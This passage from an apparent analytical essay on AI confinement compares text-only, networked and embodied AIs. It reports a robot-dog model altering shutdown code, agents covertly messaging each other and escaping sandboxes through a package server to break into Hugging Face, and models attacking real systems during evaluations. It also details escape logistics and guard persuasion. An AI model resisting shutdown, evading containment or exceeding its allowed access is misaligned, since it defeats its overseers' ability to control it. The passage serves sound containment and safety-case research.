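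At that ratio, the prisoner gets a year of thinking for every 32 seconds outside, and about 900 years during a master's eight-hour working day. The argument also holds at a thousand to one, where the prisoner would get a year in just under nine hours. He does not need a robot body, because the masters carry out his advice with their own hands.

This assumes that the masters will act on advice they do not fully understand. If they accept only yes or no answers, or build nothing they cannot check, centuries of planning may achieve little. The argument also assumes that the prisoner can escape by thinking alone, but some plans depend on facts that only an experiment can supply, and the prisoner would wait 2,700 years for a one-day experiment outside. Finally, Vinge's prisoner is a human being, who would naturally want to leave, whereas an AI like BoMAI might not, because it gains nothing from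 the outside world.

Vinge calls a mind that is only faster than ours "weakly superhuman", and expects it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He is more interested in "strongly superhuman" minds, which are also better than ours. He suggests that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years, and that the gap between people and a strongly superhuman AI may be similar. Such an AI would need less time to escape confinement, and its keepers would be less likely to see through its advice.

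An AI with a network connection does not even need people willing to act for it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no bodies. Machinery is also increasingly connected to networks. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports on a proposed standard that would let AI operate equipment such as laboratory microscopes and factory robot arms. An AI with access to such a laboratory could move physical objects without a body of its own.

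### What hands and legs add

An AI that can only communicate with its keepers needs their help to escape, but an android can act without anyone's agreement. It can pull out a plug, press a button, open an unlocked door or push aside a guard who stands in the way. It can also plug in a cable to connect a computer that an air gap had kept out of a program's reach.

An android can also physically carry data out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized disk. If the android walked one kilometre with the disk in 12 minutes, it would move 8 trillion bits at about 11 gigabits a second, not counting the time to copy the files. The 100-megabit link in the earlier example would take 22 hours to send the same model.

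On the other hand, a body has to be somewhere, and it runs out of power. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, debate in the magazine *Asterisk* when AI could do without people. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who has written about robots for years. Lee describes a prototype humanoid as something that may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Suppose an android walks at 5 kilometres an hour and its battery lasts the full two hours:

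5 × 2 = 10 kilometres

The robot could get 10 kilometres from its room on one charge, or 5 if it had to come back to recharge. To go further, it would have to find a socket and recharge there undisturbed.

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, reports that a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record. In 2025 the robots took more than two and a half hours. The new time is about 25 kilometres an hour, so Musk's idea that people could run away from a robot would not work against this one. After half an hour, a walking android could be anywhere in an area of about 20 square kilometres, compared with about 490 for an android moving at the racer's pace. But the racer had a pre-mapped track, a lane to itself and a support crew following in case something broke, so the race did not test how it would cope with an ordinary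 street.

An android on a street is also easy to spot, and people can tip it over, fence it in or wait for its battery to run down. None of that works on a copy of the AI's weights that has reached a computer abroad.

### How well AI models control robots

How much a body adds depends on what the AI can do with it. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting six large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots, in charge of a small wheeled robot and asking them to deliver butter in an office. Each model had five attempts at each of the job's five parts and five at the whole delivery. The models chose commands such as "drive" or "navigate to" and did not have to control any joints. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts (40%). Three people who used the same commands through a web page averaged 95%.

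No model noticed that the person who asked for the butter had left his desk. During testing, one model drove the robot down some stairs because nobody had told it that the robot had wheels. Another time, a model trying to warn people about stairs moved closer to photograph the stairs and drove off the edge.

These results are a year old, and newer models do much better. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine models on a pair of real robot arms. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and shutting three objects in a safe. The models chose where each gripper should go and how wide it should open, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. Each model had 20 attempts at each task, of up to 40 actions each.

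Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest mean score, 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was within a fifth of a point. The scores include partial credit, so the models did not necessarily finish half the tasks. Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval 36.1 to 59.5 days). That rate cannot continue for long because scores stop at 100%, and one more doubling would take the record to about 97%. Another reason for caution is that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, graded the recordings and was also one of the models tested.

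The arms are still slow. The fastest set-up took just over a minute for each stage of a task, at a cost of $4.51, and the cheapest took about four minutes at $0.38. The better models mostly chose the right next step, but would knock something off the table or squeeze the pen's cap so that it shot out of reach. Leet and colleagues also describe another team's trials, in which Astra could write its own control programs as well as give direct commands. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

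Legs are harder for AI models to control than arms. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that no model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up after a fall, even with the simulation paused while the model worked out each command. Without the pauses, the robot would need about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without step-by-step reasoning. Vinge imagined a mind that waits years for the world to respond, but at present the robot would fall before the model could respond to its first wobble.

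A model can get round this by leaving the quick movements to another program, as the robots in the last section do. Some models can write a good deal of the necessary software themselves. In Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, — 

an experiment at Anthropic — a researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 into an off-the-shelf robot dog and approved its commands, but gave it no other help. It finished four programming tasks, such as connecting to the dog's camera, in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The faster of two human teams had taken 181 minutes over the same tasks in August 2025, with an older Claude model to help. Opus 4.7 still could not control the dog well enough to nudge a beach ball back to base. But an AI that got hold of a strange robot might not need long to learn how to operate it.

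General-purpose models are also catching up with programs trained specifically for robots. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) gives Astra a success rate of 22.48%, against 19.34% for the best specialised program and 0.88% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. Astra did much worse on precision tasks, scoring 4% against 16.75%. According to Leet and colleagues, the same team stopped its trials on real arms after 33 attempts because Astra kept ordering unsafe movements and damaged the hardware.

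Scores fall again on harder tests. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) simulated 25 realistic jobs from fields such as manufacturing, food service and laboratory work, and three leading models completed none of them. The best model scored 32% on 25 easier tasks. Three of those tasks used humanoid bodies, and the only success among them was a football goal. Opus 5.5 worked out that it could not keep the robot upright, so it designed a kick that struck the ball as the robot fell.

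Two other comparisons are consistent with this. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a persistent gap between understanding a task and carrying it out reliably, and *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) identifies grasping and alignment as weak points across 12 sets of tasks. For now, an AI can do much less with a body than a person could. This should only partly reassure keepers, because the scores are rising quickly and because they measure useful work. A robot that lacks the skill to put the cap on a pen may still be able to knock someone over.

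### Safeguards and off switches on robots

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but Barez and his colleagues found that these safeguards may fail when a model has a robot body. The robots they tested refused openly malicious commands, but the researchers still got them to do hazardous things using only text. His article gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards fail.

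Barez explains well why safeguards for text fit robots badly. A chatbot should not give anyone a recipe for a bomb. But a robot that tilts a kettle makes the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so nobody can classify the movement as safe or dangerous without knowing what is underneath. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that when a safeguard inside the model fails, nothing outside the model stops the movement. Barez likewise wants protection that works even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. He goes too far, though, when he writes that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges as it goes along, because a locked room does not depend on anyone predicting what the android inside will do.

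A body also has needs that people can exploit. Sharrock and colleagues made models believe that their robot's battery was low and its charger broken, and offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information from a laptop in the office. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without understanding that the information on it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but told the person asking where to find the laptop. These two exchanges cannot show whether the low battery made any difference.

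The tests described so far involve people who misuse a robot. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tests whether a model will keep its own robot running. The researchers told a language model to patrol a room with a robot dog. A red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would switch the robot off at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for example by changing the code that carried it out. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Instructions to allow the shutdown made this resistance rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) dates the robot test to December 2025.

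Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate on real robots with any precision, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It is also unclear what the model was trying to do. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade test without a robot and traced one model's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish its task. The resistance vanished when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether results like these support predictions of catastrophe, and interprets most of Palisade's earlier results as possible evidence against widespread resistance. Operators still cannot switch off a robot that stays on to finish its patrol, but clearer instructions may be a large part of the remedy.

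The dog did not need its legs to resist, either. The camera showed the model that somebody had pressed the button, and the model then changed some code, which it could have done without a body. Its operators could have prevented this by wiring the button directly to the battery. A dog that ran away from the button, or stood in front of it, would be better evidence that a body makes an AI harder to switch off.

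### Why an AI might need people

The android in Case C cannot run a power station or make computer chips. After it escaped, it would still depend on people for electricity and spare parts, as would any AI at large on the internet. Some people therefore argue that an AI that cares about its future has a reason to keep humanity alive, because if it killed everyone, the power would soon fail and nobody would repair its computers. A large workforce of capable robots would remove that reason.

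Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. It would need robots to run the mines, chip factories and power plants, and to repair one another. She thinks AI would probably have to become self-sufficient before it could drive humanity extinct. She guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

Dependence is a weaker protection than it may sound. It gives an AI a reason to keep enough people at work, but no reason to leave them free or to stay in its box. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Cotra points out that if AI needed only a few thousand or a few hundred people, it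 might manage with a small group that it had coerced or that had willingly changed sides. An AI that does not care about its own future, or that miscalculates, has no such reason to hold back.

The number of robots needed is very large. Cotra believes that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. If they made 10,000 one year and doubled output every year after, they would make about 10 million in the eleventh year. If every robot lasted, about 20 million would then be at work, which is at least comparable with the number of people AI needs now. Lee worries about durability and gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If each robot worked for only a week and nobody repaired it, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any one time.

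### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of that happening within twenty years is less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their brains, which are improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine control of human ones. He also expects everything physical to take longer than it should. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid that can do what a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines.

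Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because there is money in it, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also learn by trial and error. She adds that AI might not need humanoid robots, since a superintelligent system in a data centre could direct laboratory research that led to tiny self-copying machines. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

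The tests on robot arms give Cotra some support. In trials by Leet and colleagues, all the models used the same arms and grippers. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts and the four weaker ones in at most 25%, so better models did get more out of the same hardware. But the hardware also mattered. When the task was to stand up bottles that were almost out of the arms' reach, the models stood up one bottle in six of 180 attempts and never stood up two. Gemini 4 Argon took so long to think that an arm sometimes overheated while holding itself up.

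None of these trials shows how long a robot lasts or what it costs to repair, and Lee's argument depends largely on those two things. Ten years seems short for automating every mine and factory that chips depend on. But with his figure of under 10% within twenty years, Lee gives little weight to the possibility that AI will speed up the engineering, or to the cheap robots with poor hands that he himself thinks could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them.

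### Four AIs compared

The table compares four versions of one capable AI. Each embodied version has a single android, which the keepers have not yet locked up.

| AI | What it can do directly | What it needs from others | How its keepers can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Show words to whoever reads its screen | Somebody to act on the words | Stop reading and switch off the computer |
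| Networked | Break into computers, copy itself, contact people anywhere and operate connected machines | Physical work that no connected machine can do | Cut the connection before it has copied itself elsewhere |
| Embodied, no network | Use force, open doors, plug in cables and carry things | Electricity, repairs and time to travel | Lock it in, or catch it and check that it has left no copies |
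| Networked and embodied | All of the above | Electricity, chips and repairs, until robots can supply them | Secure the computers, the android and every connection between them |

On present evidence, a network connection adds more to the danger than a single android does. AI agents have already broken into a company over the internet, while the best models still drop things when they control a robot arm. A networked AI can also be in many places at once. But the android may be the greater danger to somebody standing next to it, because it could injure them in a second without planning or help.

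A body and a network connection together are more dangerous than either alone, because each can make up for what the other lacks. If a computer is offline, the AI can send the android to connect it. If the android comes to a door with a keypad, the AI can search the building's computers for the code or email a caretaker to ask him to open the door. Keepers who had to give a capable AI one or the other would probably be safer giving it the body, locking the door and keeping people out of its reach.

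## Whether people guard an AI less well when it has a body

Confining an android in a locked room depends on guards who keep the door locked and are willing to switch the android off. The AI-box games suggest that some people can be persuaded to let an AI out through text alone. A body might make guards easier to persuade, because people treat a robot in front of them partly as they would treat a person, but it might also make guards more careful.

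The review *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) uses the term "embodiment hypothesis" for the idea that a physical body measurably changes how social interactions go and how people perceive them. Most sociable robots do not need to move objects to do their jobs, so the review calls their advantage over a cheaper character on a screen "less obvious".

### Letting a robot through a door

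In March 2016 a small wheeled robot waited outside two student residences at Harvard University and asked passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator drove it and chose its phrases. The doors opened only with a card, and signs warned residents not to let anyone follow them inside. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes 72 trials with 108 people, who met the robot alone or in groups.

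Three of the 16 people who met the plain robot alone let it in (19%), compared with 10 of 14 groups (71%). When the researchers gave the robot a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in (76%). One group asked the plain robot whether it had a card, and let it in even though it only repeated its request.

In 13 of the 15 trials in which someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, they still helped it. The link between mentioning a bomb and helping was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and some of these people may have thought of a bomb only afterwards, when an interviewer asked what had worried them.

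The robot was not unusually good at getting through doors. Booth and colleagues cite a report on American airports in 1999, in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The places and years differ too much for a close comparison, but the human agents succeeded more often than the robot did when it carried cookies. The difference between groups and lone people is more useful to keepers. A second guard may not help if the two decide together at the door, so it would be safer to have each guard approve an opening separately.

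People also followed a robot when they had a good reason not to. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) first had each participant interact with a robot during an ordinary task, then staged an emergency with fire alarms and artificial smoke. According to Booth and colleagues, all 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had earlier led along obviously roundabout routes. Several said they had trusted a lit sign on the robot that read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT".

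In both experiments, people responded to what the robot appeared to be for. A cleaner or a visiting engineer might mistake an android for a delivery robot, but a guard who knows it well would not.

### Switching a robot off

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions, while an experimenter secretly controlled it from another room. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, saying "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared.

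Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the other 42. Eight of these 14 people said they left it on because they felt sorry for it, and six because they did not want to act against its will. Those who switched it off took 10 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. An android walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in five seconds, so the delay could matter if the guard is trying to stop it.

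The announcement left the choice to the participants, so leaving the robot on broke no rule. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the experimenter instead told 106 people at the start to switch the robot off when they had finished working with it. At the end the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. That is about the same proportion as in the earlier experiment, although this time people had to disregard an instruction.

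Attitudes to robots mattered in both experiments. In the trials by Őrsi and colleagues, people with favourable attitudes were more likely to leave the robot on. In those by Horstmann and colleagues, the robot's objection did not noticeably delay people with strongly negative attitudes. People who dislike robots might therefore make better guards.

Most people still pressed the switch. Őrsi and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and others, in which every participant switched off a robot despite being told that this would erase its memories and personality. Participants hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been clever and agreeable.

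A robot can have some effect on people without looking human or speaking. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial arm that moved as if it were interested, and then to switch it off. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of those 20 described this in negative terms, mostly about death. For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up before shutting down, and 17 of 20 described it neutrally, for example as going to sleep.

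These are descriptions of a shutdown, not refusals to carry one out. They come from interviews right after a single shutdown, so they do not show how someone would feel after doing it every evening for a month. A gentler shutdown might make a guard less reluctant, but the students who saw the arm fold up also liked it more and rated it more intelligent.

### The same robot in the room and on a screen

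The experiments so far show that people do favours for robots, but they don't show that the body is the reason. In the Nao experiment, both groups had the same robot in front of them. Thirteen people left it on in one group and 1 in the other, and the difference came from the robot's spoken plea to stay on. A chatbot that made the same plea might have had the same effect. To find out what the body contributes, researchers have to keep the request the same and change only the body.

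*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011) comes closer to this question. Participants moved books at the request of a robot that was either in the room or on video. When the robot gave an unusual instruction, to throw a book into a bin, people were more likely to obey if it was in the room. They also kept further away from it when it was physically there.

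*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, likewise found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. It assessed the direction of the effects but not their size, so keepers can't learn from it how much influence a body adds. Throwing a book away is also a much smaller decision than releasing an AI.

Most of these robots followed scripts or had human operators, whereas an android controlled by a general AI could answer whatever the guard said. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) came closer to this by connecting a language model to Pepper, a humanoid robot. The robot's gestures and voice particularly impressed the participants, and it kept complimenting them whether or not they took its advice. The findings are preliminary, and a gesture that impresses people does not necessarily change their decisions.

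### Persuasion by text alone

There is much better evidence on how well an AI without a body can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the change in their agreement compared with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

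| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them. They still finished 4.1 points behind it. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

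The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

An android that relied on its voice might lose some of the advantage that the AI had in text, unless its keepers also gave it a screen. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, it would need about two minutes to speak one of those 294-word replies, and the guard could interrupt. Many people could read the same reply in little more than a minute.

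When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading does little to make confinement safer, because a guard only has to stay persuaded long enough to open a door.

A guard who talks with one AI every day would also give it many chances to learn what persuades him, though how much this would help the AI is unclear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one group of researchers who found messages tailored to a person's psychology significantly more persuasive, and another who found that personalisation made only a small difference.

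### How much a body could add

One could conclude from the experiments with robots that a body gives an AI extra influence over its guards, or from the experiments with text that an AI is already so persuasive that a body would add little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some support for the second view. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. But a person on video is not in the room, and the comparisons between robots in the room and robots on screens suggest that physical presence matters.

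The two sets of experiments also measured different things. The AI in the text experiments changed people's opinions and persuaded them to make small donations, whereas most of the robots asked for a favour that took a few seconds. A guard knows that releasing an AI is a serious decision and will probably want reasons, but he may hold a door for an android carrying a tray without thinking. An AI on a screen can also ask for small favours, such as plugging in a cable, but an android has many more everyday opportunities to ask.

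A body, then, probably does little to make an AI's arguments more persuasive but more to make people comply with its casual requests. The evidence about requests is weak, because only the comparisons with screens isolate the effect of the robot's presence, and the requests in those comparisons were trivial.

A body can also make people more cautious. At Harvard, 13 of the 16 people who met the plain robot alone did not let it in. One of them ran to fetch a security guard, and another backed away and used a different door. A chat window would probably not have frightened anyone that much. The operator in Cohen's sealed room would have even more reason to be careful if he were locked in with an android.

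### A test with trained guards

None of these experiments tested trained guards who worked beside a capable AI for weeks and knew it might try to manipulate them. The participants were mostly students or paid online survey takers, and they did not know what the researchers were testing. Their encounters lasted minutes. The gatekeepers in the AI-box games knew what to expect, but they faced a human player who could only type.

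The missing conditions could change the results in either direction. A guard with a job to lose should resist better than a student, but a capable AI could do much more than repeat a scripted plea. Over several weeks, the guard might get used to switching the android off, or he might grow attached to it, as Caleb does to Ava.

An experiment could test this by hiring people with security training and warning them that the AI will try to get out. Each would work a daily shift for four weeks and lose a large bonus if he released it. The same model, with the same instructions, would deal with every guard in one of four ways:

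- text at full speed,
- text at the pace of speech,
- a talking android on a live video screen, or
- the same android in the room, behind glass.

The "release" would open a door into a second locked room, so the AI would stay confined even if the guards failed. Besides full releases, the experimenters would count small lapses, such as leaving the android on after hours or passing something through the hatch. They would also time how long each guard took to switch the AI off when told to.

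If physical presence adds influence, guards who share a room with the android should release the AI more often than guards who see it on a screen. If text is already persuasive enough, guards who read text at full speed should release the AI at least as often as those in the room with the android. Both results could occur, since presence might help the android about as much as slow speech hinders it. All four groups might also release the AI equally often, while the guards in the room make more small mistakes.

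A later round could vary the body itself. *A Matter of Height* (2025) tested whether a robot's height affects how readily people agree to do a tedious task. Its robot is a useful model because the designers can change its height by adding or removing modules, without altering anything else.

The four-week experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20% of guards released the AI in one group and 40% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 80 guards in each of the four groups, or roughly 320 in all. That would be expensive, but a company that planned to keep a capable android for years would have good reason to pay for it.

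## How to specify the boundary of a confined AI

A company that had tested its guards for four weeks would probably cite the results to argue that its android is safe to keep. That argument can fail even if the guards are excellent, because "boxed" may mean different things in different steps of the argument.

Suppose the company has already run its model on an isolated computer, where a reviewer reads every answer before passing it on. It now installs the model in an android, as in Case A, and reasons as follows:

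1. While the model is boxed it cannot hurt anyone, because nothing leaves the box except answers that a reviewer has approved.
2. The android carries the model on board, has no radio and stays in a locked room, so the model is still boxed.
3. The model therefore still cannot hurt anyone.
4. A cleaner can safely go into the room.

The claim that only approved answers get out is fair, at least if the reviewer understands them, but it concerns an AI whose information channels the company controls. The claim that the android is boxed concerns an AI in a closed place. If the company means controlled channels in both claims, it cannot call the android boxed, because the cleaner will see and hear it with no reviewer in between. If it means a closed place, it has no grounds for saying that only approved answers get out. A closed place would also not protect the cleaner, who would be inside it. A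 limit on the android's effects might have protected her, but the company has not set one.

People can make the same mistake in the other direction. An engineer shows that a small robot's motors are too weak to injure anybody, and a colleague records the robot as boxed. Someone else reads the record and connects the robot to the internet.

A simple remedy is to replace "boxed" with what it meant when the company gathered its evidence. The second line then becomes "The android has no radio and stays in a locked room, so nothing leaves except answers that a reviewer has approved", which few people would accept.

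Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". Moving a model from a computer into a body changes the context, so the company needs a new argument even though the weights are the same.

Keepers can also stick to one definition and still be wrong about where the boundary is. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that they had made this mistake.

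### Anthropic's practice networks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. Anthropic ran some of these tests with an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic believed the boundary enclosed a private practice network, and it told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access.

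In fact the machines had live internet access, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six test runs, models got into the real systems of three organisations. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and a model that could not reach the fictional target attacked the real site. In another run, harmful software released by the model ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that the model did not know existed.

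The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, since these were separate incidents, not a controlled comparison.

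Part of this boundary was therefore only a sentence in the models' instructions, and the sentence was false. It may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real computers as if they were fake. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems it was allowed to attack.

The same mistake could injure someone if the AI had a body. Suppose keepers test a model in a simulated body, as in Case D, and then connect it to real motors without changing its instructions. If the model still has reason to think the people it sees are simulated, it may push one aside to get to a door. A boundary specification should therefore record what the keepers have told the AI about its surroundings, and someone should check that what they told it is true.

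Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, so the six bad ones amount to about one in 23,500. That rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because the earliest incident dates from April and Anthropic found it only when it began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Keepers therefore cannot infer from a lack of outside complaints that a boundary is holding.

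Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began. It then committed to monitoring test transcripts continuously, checking its partners' systems more rigorously, and holding test environments to the same security standard as any other system that runs its models.

### OpenAI's package server

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July started in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had switched off internet access for many of its training tasks and intended most agents to have no contact with each other. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a server inside its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this was partly a safety measure, because the sandboxes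 would not have to contact public sites directly.

OpenAI thought of the boundary as the wall of each sandbox, with one narrow opening for software. But agents in many separate sandboxes could use the same server, and the server could reach the internet. In May, agents began leaving messages for each other on the server, and later that month they found a way to get onto the internet through it. The actual boundary included the server, every other sandbox connected to it, and any outside systems the server could contact.

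People at OpenAI saw parts of this at the time:

- In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents that were misusing the server, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the server crash. OpenAI took it offline the next day, made repairs and resumed its cyber-security tests on 7 July.
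- By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents with the break-in.

OpenAI made that connection 55 days after the agents first used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI is the only source for much of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

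The agents also had a reason to keep looking for a way out. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the server. If keepers tell an android to fetch a box from a cupboard, forgetting that they have locked the cupboard, the android may start looking for tools. It would be safer to give an AI a permitted way to report that it cannot do a task, and to reward it for doing so when appropriate.

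On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test, cut the sandboxes' outgoing connections and removed the software server from that part of its network. It later put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work. It also required its strictest safeguards for all cyber-security work and for its Astra models. In August many of those workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

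The new arrangements failed on 20 September, when a model in training got onto the internet through an error in the network settings. This time OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert 3 minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

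OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape and to contact agents they should not be able to reach. The second test matters because, in May, agents had begun contacting each other before any of them got onto the internet through the server.

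### Containment in a safety case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls those an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

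Under the guidelines, developers should attack their own containment defences using models from the training runs those defences have to contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the list of targets, which includes the sandbox, the infrastructure that hosts it, the outer perimeter and "all services that the model could touch during training". OpenAI had overlooked those services in the spring. For an android, the equivalent list would include everything it can touch with its hands.

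Developers should also store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Babcock and colleagues had asked for trustworthy logs ten years earlier.

The rules also require someone from another team to look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, according to Bu (卜) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The developer must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case. In early July 2026, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found in the server and resumed testing within days. A rule like this would have required it to check whether its argument for containment still held before resuming.

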